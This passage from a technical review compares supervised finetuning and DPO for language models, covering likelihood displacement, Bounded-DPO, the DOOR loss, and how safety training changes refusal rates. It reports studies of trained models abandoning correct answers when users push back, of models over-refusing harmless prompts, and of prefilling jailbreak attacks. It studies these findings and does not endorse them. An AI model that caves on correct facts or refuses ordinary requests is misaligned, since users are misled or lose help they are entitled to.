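| SFT on the best responses | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, rejected responses from the current model | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, worst response rejected | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

SFT and DPO with the model's own responses gave nearly the same results, as the theorem predicts. DPO scored slightly higher on all five benchmarks with one set of prompts and on four of the five with a second set. The pull towards the reference model could explain this small lead.

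Ordinary DPO, with the worst responses rejected, did better than SFT on all five benchmarks, by an average of 2.6 points. Differences in training settings may account for some of the lead, but the theorem doesn't cover this case, because the worst of five responses is not a random draw from the model.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rejected response has a limited effect, but the effect appears moderate in their UltraFeedback results. The five-benchmark average was 62.0 when the rejected response was the second best of the five and 64.3 when it was the worst. With prompts from Open Assistant 2, the corresponding averages were 56.1 and 56.6.

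They have good evidence that the chosen response matters more. When they raised its quality and kept the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses about the same, the AlpacaEval score rose by 7 to 9 points. When they kept the chosen responses identical and widened the gap, the score rose by only about 1 point.

### Which result applies to which data

The two papers are compatible for the most part, because they cover different kinds of data.

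| Chosen responses, compared with the model's own | Rejected responses | SFT on the chosen responses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse still | Harms the model | Small gain |
| Equal | From a smaller model | Slight harm | Small gain |
| Better | The model's own | Gain | About the same gain |
| Better | Much worse than the chosen ones | Gain | Somewhat larger gain |
| Much better | Also much better | Gain | Harm |

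The last row comes from Geng and colleagues' experiments with Qwen 2.5 72B. When they paired its responses with those of the 32B or 14B model, DPO lowered the score of the model they were training, probably because it reduced the probability of responses that were better than the trained model's own. SFT on the 72B model's responses raised the score.

The two studies still disagree about how much it helps to improve the chosen responses further once they are better than the model's own. Geng and colleagues found that further improvements added little, whereas Pan and colleagues found steady gains. The choice of benchmarks explains part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues' gains were largest on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, and much smaller on tests with definite answers. In one of their comparisons, better chosen responses added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval but only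 0.7 on GSM8K. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, most of which have definite answers.

A modern assistant trained on the HH dataset would mostly fall in the first row of the table, since it already handles harmful requests better than Anthropic's 2022 models did. SFT would then harm it, as it harmed Phi-3-mini on similar data. The small gain from DPO isn't assured, because none of the contrastive losses made Phi-3-mini safer.

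### What a fixed pair of models teaches by accident

If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well. If a feature such as a bulleted list appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, someone who looks only at that feature can identify the chosen response with an accuracy of

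$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

With shares of 80 and 30 percent, the accuracy is 75 percent. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce that accuracy. With many models, a given model sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so habits unrelated to quality tend to cancel out.

Length and formatting can be strong clues to which response was chosen. Qwen3-4B's responses were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82 percent of pairs. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting, such as bold text and hash signs, perfectly separated chosen from rejected responses for one pair of models.

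Curci and colleagues then trained small and mid-sized models on the same prompts with different sources of responses. The original dataset, in which a judge ranked responses from many models, raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Mixing responses from nine models without a judge worked better than single pairs for three of the four models trained, but still much worse than the judged dataset, so a lack of variety explains only part of the single pairs' failure.

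This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result from Geng and colleagues, who matched Tülu 3 and repeated the result on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Curci and colleagues mostly trained smaller or older models and used other pairs of models to write the responses. They didn't rerun the original experiment, so it isn't clear which difference matters. A developer can't assume that any large model paired with any small one will work.

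Blank and colleagues found that training on Olmo 3's preference data had another kind of unwanted effect, making the model more likely to abandon correct answers when challenged. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected to each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?". The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before DPO and 32 percent afterwards.

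Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs contained a factual correction by a user, and none showed the assistant wrongly giving in to one. The trained model's tendency to give in seems to come from the difference between the two source models. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses in half of the data, gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35 percent of the time. When the labels were swapped, the rate was 0.6 percent. Across 15 pairs of source models, the ratio of their rates explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

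SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's increase in the unwanted behaviour, while six other contrastive objectives matched or exceeded DPO. The comparison taught more than the better response alone here, but what it added was more of the unwanted behaviour. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a detection method linked most closely to the behaviour didn't reduce it.

### Wrong steps in mathematics

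A correct answer can contain bad reasoning, which SFT teaches along with the good. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, studied this with Llama2-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B on school and competition mathematics. In one problem, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet and receives $45 more, and the question is how much more she needs. A model's solution needlessly doubled 100 to get 200, then halved a number to get back to 50, and gave the correct answer, $5. A checker that looks only at the answer accepts this solution.

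They first finetuned a model on solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then sampled new solutions from the finetuned model, kept the correct ones, and finetuned the base model on those. This was about as effective as doubling the number of problems. But as they added more correct solutions for the same problems, the results stopped improving and sometimes got worse. When they inserted misleading steps into solutions that still ended correctly, the model trained on them did worse than the one that had generated the solutions.

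Wrong solutions helped, but only when the training pairs showed where the error was. For each problem, Setlur and colleagues did the following:

1. Sample eight wrong solutions from the finetuned model.
2. After each step of a wrong solution, have the model finish the problem several times, and estimate its chance of still reaching the right answer.
3. Find the first step at which this chance is lowest.
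4. Cut the solution off after that step, and use it as the rejected response, with a correct solution as the chosen one.

If the chance of success after successive steps is 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the solution went wrong at the third step. DPO on these pairs performed as well as SFT on about eight times as many problems, though this comparison leaves out the considerable computation needed for all the extra attempts.

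Ordinary DPO, which paired a correct solution with a complete but incorrect one from the same model, did no better than SFT. The theorem by Pan and colleagues helps explain why, although its conditions hold only roughly here because the rejected solutions were all wrong and weren't resampled during training. Most steps in a complete solution from the model are ones it would write anyway, and many of them are correct. Cutting the solution off at the error removes the later steps, so more of the contrast falls on the wrong step.

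Whether the method works also depends on the starting model. In a toy task of finding a path through a graph, it worked well on a model that had trained briefly but did not improve one that had already memorised its training examples.

These results are from June 2024. More recent recipes often handle errors in mathematics with reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the final answer. Olmo 3's reasoning models are trained this way after SFT and DPO, and its developers found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT.

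### Opposite mistakes in counselling

In motivational interviewing, a counsellor helps clients find their own reasons to change. When a client argues against changing, the counsellor can make one of two opposite mistakes, either dropping the goal to keep the client comfortable or arguing and lecturing. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, built preference data that differed in which of these mistakes the rejected responses contained.

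They trained Qwen3-8B and had a language model compare its replies with the original model's on 142 test conversations. The judge decided which reply stayed more focused on the client's goal (*goal persistence*) and which better respected the client's position (*attunement*). A win rate of 0.50 means no change.

| Training | Goal persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| None, with an added instruction | 0.45 | 0.81 |
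| SFT on good replies | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| DPO, rejecting replies that drop the goal | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| DPO, rejecting both mistakes | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| DPO, rejecting confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 |

SFT on good examples made the model less persistent and hardly more attuned. A likely reason for the drop in persistence is that the examples were less persistent than the model's own replies. The original model averaged 2.92 out of 3 for goal persistence, but an example needed only a 2 to count as good. If so, this is the same case as the first row of the earlier table, but limited to persistence.

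Attunement rose to 0.61 when the rejected replies were confrontational, so the comparison taught the model something that the good replies alone did not. But goal persistence fell here too, probably because insistent replies are often the ones that stick to the goal. In one test, a client said that five or six beers over an evening wasn't much. The original model replied that this can still be binge drinking, while the trained model told the client that was a good point.

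A comparison does little to correct a mistake the model rarely makes. Rejecting replies that drop the goal had no clear effect. The original model dropped the goal in only 8.5 percent of its replies, compared with 35 percent for confrontation, so there was little to correct.

The study is small, with about 500 to 1,000 pairs in each training set for this model. Three trained human coders agreed little with each other about goal persistence (kappa = 0.13), though their majority agreed with the judge in 76 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. For a developer who mainly wants attunement, the added instruction worked better than any of the training and reduced persistence less than SFT did.

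Chen and colleagues also tried rejected replies that another model had written while playing a bad counsellor. Qwen3-8B learned to rank these pairs correctly about 80 percent of the time, but its own replies didn't change. It was already unlikely to write such replies, so making them even less likely had no visible effect. Delta learning works with rejected responses from other models, but it uses hundreds of thousands of pairs and relies on broad differences in quality. To correct one mistake with a few hundred pairs, a developer probably needs examples of the model itself making that mistake.

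## How can training against rejected responses backfire?

Training against a rejected response can make the chosen response less likely too, and the lost probability can go to responses worse than both. In one example, researchers used DPO to make a model refuse harmful prompts more often, but it ended up refusing them less than half as often as before.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. Suppose training lowers a chosen response's log-probability by 20 and the rejected one's by 60. The gap has grown by 40, so the loss has fallen a long way, even though the chosen response is now almost 500 million times less likely. Other responses must gain the probability these two lost, and the loss has no term that controls which ones.

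*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, such as the same refusal in slightly different words, but catastrophic if they are much worse.

### One prompt and one token

In October 2024, Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can happen even in a very simple setting. The prompt asked a model whether it would make a certain statement, and the model answered with one token. They briefly trained the model on such answers with SFT, then ran DPO on a single prompt.

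| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | None of note |

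In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. The catastrophic cases came from pairs with similar meanings.

In OLMo-1B the catastrophic phase was short. After five training steps the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, but by step 25 nearly all the probability was on a lower-case "no". A normal training run could still stop during the catastrophic phase, because it may take only a few steps on any one kind of pair.

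The explanation lies in how a model computes its logits. It summarises the text so far in a vector, the *hidden state*, and each token has an output vector of its own. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so the logit of any token $z$ changes in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_c - W_r)$$

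where $W$ stands for an output vector. Suppose "Yes" has the vector (1, 0.5), "No" has (−1, 0.5) and "Never", a stronger denial, has (−2, 0). Then "No" minus "Never" is (1, 0.5), which points towards "Yes". One step of that size changes the logits by −0.75 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1.25 for "Yes". The lead of "No" over "Never" has grown, as the loss rewards, but "Yes" is the token that gains.

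Training also changes the output vectors, which makes the chosen token more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that with a single pair of one-token responses, the chosen token can't become less likely if training changes only those vectors. Any drop in its probability comes from changes to the shared hidden state. The earlier four-response example left out the hidden state, so it made DPO look safer than it is.

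### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two moderately safe models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. They took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests an assistant should decline, and had each model write two responses to each. A judge model labelled the responses. Refusals were always preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. They ran one pass of DPO on 85 percent of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

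The models already declined most of the prompts, so in more than 70 percent of the pairs both responses were refusals.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO | Change in the chosen responses' log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. Safety training often trades some safety for helpfulness, but this dataset had no helpfulness pairs. IPO caused the same problem.

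The training run lasted only about a dozen updates, but it used the highest learning rate the researchers tried at which the loss still ended lower than it began. A lower learning rate might have done less damage.

For the request about the neighbours, the chosen response might be "I can't help you frighten them" and the rejected one "I won't help you scare anyone". The rejected response gets much of its probability from the model's general tendency to decline, so training against it may weaken that tendency. This can't fully explain the effect, though, because Razin and colleagues found that refusal rates also fell when they trained on only the pairs with two non-refusals. If DPO simply weakened whatever the two responses shared, that training should have raised refusal rates.

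### Scoring the similarity of a pair

To find the pairs that cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Add up the model's hidden states over all the positions in the chosen response and call the sum $H_c$. Do the same for the rejected response to get $H_r$. Then take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the chosen one:

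$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

Suppose $H_c$ has length 10. The score is 0 if $H_r$ is identical to $H_c$, −100 if $H_r$ is at right angles to it, and +100 if $H_r$ points the same way but is twice as long. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

They tested this on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, by training models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. In UltraFeedback, every higher-scoring set produced more displacement than the sets below it, for every model. With the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen responses became more likely. *Edit distance*, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement, so a developer can't find the risky pairs by looking for similar wording. Computing the CHES score requires no training, only one pass of the model over the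 data.

The score also tends to rise with the length of the rejected response, whatever its content, because hidden states in current models nearly always have a positive inner product with one another. Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version of the score for the refusal data.

### Filtering the pairs or adding an SFT term

They compared three remedies. One added the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss, much as ORPO and CPO do with their own preference losses. Another replaced the models' own responses with "gold" pairs, in which people had labelled one response a refusal and the other a non-refusal. The third kept only the 5 percent of the original pairs with the lowest CHES scores.

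| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the SFT term |

Filtering beat the SFT term even though the researchers had tuned the term's weight for the highest refusal rate. The filtered set had fewer than 20 pairs, and pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest scores. Training on a few clear contrasts worked better than training on hundreds of unclear ones. None of the runs used an equally small random sample, so some of the protection may have come from training less, although that wouldn't explain why refusal rates rose. The gold run's learning rate was one fifth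 of the others', which may have helped it.

The chosen responses became much less likely in the filtered run, but the model refused more often. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals. A drop in the chosen responses' log-probability is a warning sign, but a developer has to count refusals to know whether the shift is harmful.

No run used SFT alone, so the experiment doesn't directly compare imitation with contrast, but the make-up of the pairs allows a rough prediction of what SFT would have done. If Llama refused 74.4 percent of the time and at least 70 percent of its pairs were two refusals, at most about 9 percent of the pairs contained exactly one refusal. Between 74 and 79 percent of the chosen responses would then be refusals, and SFT would move the model's refusal rate towards that range. SFT would probably have helped very little, but there is no obvious way it could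 have cut the refusal rate to 33 percent.

To train harmful framing out of a model, the natural preference pair is a clean refusal chosen over a refusal that agrees the neighbours are thieves. Because both responses decline, such pairs may well be the kind that lowered refusal rates here. Filtering them out would remove the examples that teach the model to avoid the framing. Adding an SFT term on the clean refusal looks like the better remedy for these pairs, though nobody seems to have tested it.

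### How a suppressed response comes to dominate

The DPO loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, but if the chosen response starts with a probability of 0.4, its log-probability can rise by at most about 0.9. Training can therefore lower the loss further by making the rejected response less likely than by making the chosen response more likely.

Pushing down an unlikely response also causes what Ren and Sutherland named the *squeezing effect*. A downward step of size 1 on one token raises every other token's logit by that other token's own probability, so the most likely token gains most. Suppose that at some position in the rejected response, the model gives the most likely token 60 percent, two alternatives 30 and 9 percent, and the rejected token 1 percent. After one such step, the most likely token has 68 percent and the alternatives have 25 and 6. The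 rejected token loses less than one percentage point, so most of the gain comes from the alternatives. If the most likely token is also a bad continuation, the step makes that bad continuation more likely.

Cho and colleagues designed *Bounded-DPO* (2025) to limit the rejected response's influence. In the loss, they replace the trained model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

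$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

The reference model never changes, so the mixture can't fall below its second term. At $\lambda = 0.5$, reducing the rejected response's probability to zero only halves the mixture.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, and training lowers these to 0.2 and 0.001. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, even though the chosen response is now half as likely. The Bounded-DPO loss stays at 0.69.

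Bounded-DPO also weakens the downward push on the rejected response as that response becomes less likely. It multiplies the push from ordinary DPO by the trained model's share of the mixture, which in this example starts at one half and falls to about 1 percent when the rejected response's probability reaches 0.001. From then on, training mostly pushes up the chosen response's probability.

Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response's probability never falls below $(1 - \lambda)$ times its starting value. The proof covers a single pair and assumes the loss falls at every step, so the bound may not hold in a real run over thousands of pairs.

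Tests of the method used Qwen2.5 models that had already gone through SFT on the chosen responses. The instruction-following scores are from IFEval and the mathematics scores are from GSM8K.

| Training | Instructions, 0.5B model | Instructions, 7B model | Mathematics, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.0 | – | – |
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
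| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO came first each time, but by small margins and with only one run per setting. The experiments didn't test safety, so it is unknown whether the method would have prevented the loss of refusals.

### Later findings

Displacement can begin late in training. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), a chosen response's log-probability rises slowly under DPO and then declines, while the rejected response's falls throughout. *ACPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that process images and text, including one DPO run where the chosen log-probability declined markedly after step 1,000. A developer who checks the chosen responses only early in training could miss the decline.

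Several newer methods train less strongly against rejected responses that are already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) does this because lowering their probability further teaches the model little and can still shift probability in harmful ways. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a "cooling weight", which approaches zero as the response's average token probability falls. On a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised accuracy on MMBench, a test of image understanding, from 84.9 to 89.6 percent. SFT raised it to 86.2 percent, and ordinary DPO left it unchanged.

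An SFT term can keep the likelihood of the chosen responses steady without preventing damage elsewhere. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about company filings, using DPO plus an SFT term of weight 0.5. The chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96 percent of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected responses came from making the rejected ones less likely.

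Yuan then tested three tasks over eight runs. Accuracy barely changed at extracting facts from a filing (−0.6 percentage points), but fell by 3.5 points at writing commands for a software tool and by 30 points at sorting questions into five categories. The sorting task requires a bare label as the answer, but the preference data had no examples of it, and most chosen responses were about 200 words long. Yuan didn't run a version without the SFT term, so the damage could just as easily have come from imitating long answers as from suppressing the rejected ones. The study didn't cover refusals.

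The improved losses may not help much in general. Yuan cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat ordinary DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons.

### Training refusals and suppressing harm separately

DPO gives a pair less weight as the chosen response's lead over the rejected one grows, so it can nearly stop pushing up a chosen refusal while that refusal is still becoming less likely. In the example at the start of this section, with $\beta = 0.1$, the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.018, so DPO does almost nothing to make the refusal more likely again.

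Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, split the two jobs for this reason. Their loss, DOOR, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x, y_{r,\le k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta(y_r)\big)$$

The first term is SFT on a refusal $y_c$ that follows the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $y_r$, as in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*. The second term lowers the probability of the harmful answer without using the refusal. Apart from a constant factor, it is the loss Duan and colleagues got by removing the chosen responses from DPO. A third loss, ordinary SFT on harmless instructions, preserves the model's general abilities.

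A second version, W-DOOR, gives each token of the refusal its own weight. The weight is large if a safer model, such as one already trained with DPO, assigns the token a much higher probability than the reference model does. Words such as "Sorry" and "However" therefore count for more. In principle, this could also reduce the learning of harmful framing, since a safer model should be less likely than the reference model to write "thieves", which would bring that word's weight below 1. However, Zhao and colleagues designed the weights to strengthen refusals, not for this purpose.

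They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B on refusals paired with harmful answers, which came from a copy of each model finetuned to comply. Both versions of the method made jailbreaks much less successful, especially *prefilling* attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. The training closely resembles these attacks, so the improvement against multi-turn conversations and other attacks outside the training data is more impressive. Ordinary DPO, however, made refusal tokens less likely than they were in the original model, even though each pair clearly contrasted refusing with complying.

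### What imitation keeps

Supervised finetuning directly raises the probability of the chosen refusal until the model has learned it. A contrastive objective increases the refusal's lead over the rejected response, and its effect fades as that lead grows. The lead can grow even while the refusal becomes less likely, because the rejected response's probability can fall faster.

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, show both the difference in current practice and a drawback of training directly against rejected responses. They ran SFT on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers, then DPO, and tested the models on about 12,000 Arabic prompts. The table gives the four models for which they measured both stages directly.

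| Model | Harmful prompts refused, SFT | Harmful prompts refused, then DPO | Harmless prompts refused, SFT | Harmless prompts refused, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 92.3% | 88.1% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.8% | 86.1% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% | 89.5% | 18.6% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8% | 96.2% | 22.0% | 31.3% |

DPO made three of the four models refuse harmful prompts less often. Displacement may not be the cause, because half of the pairs favoured a helpful answer to a harmless prompt over a refusal, which deliberately trains the model to refuse less. The two Qwen models became somewhat less safe but also refused fewer harmless prompts. ALLaM's safety fell by 4 points with almost no reduction in over-refusal.

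When Zbib and colleagues ran SFT on refusals alone, nothing counteracted the direct push toward refusing. Three of their five models refused more than 80 percent of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30. Mixing in helpful answers largely fixed this, and for most of the models the best mixture was only 5 percent refusals.
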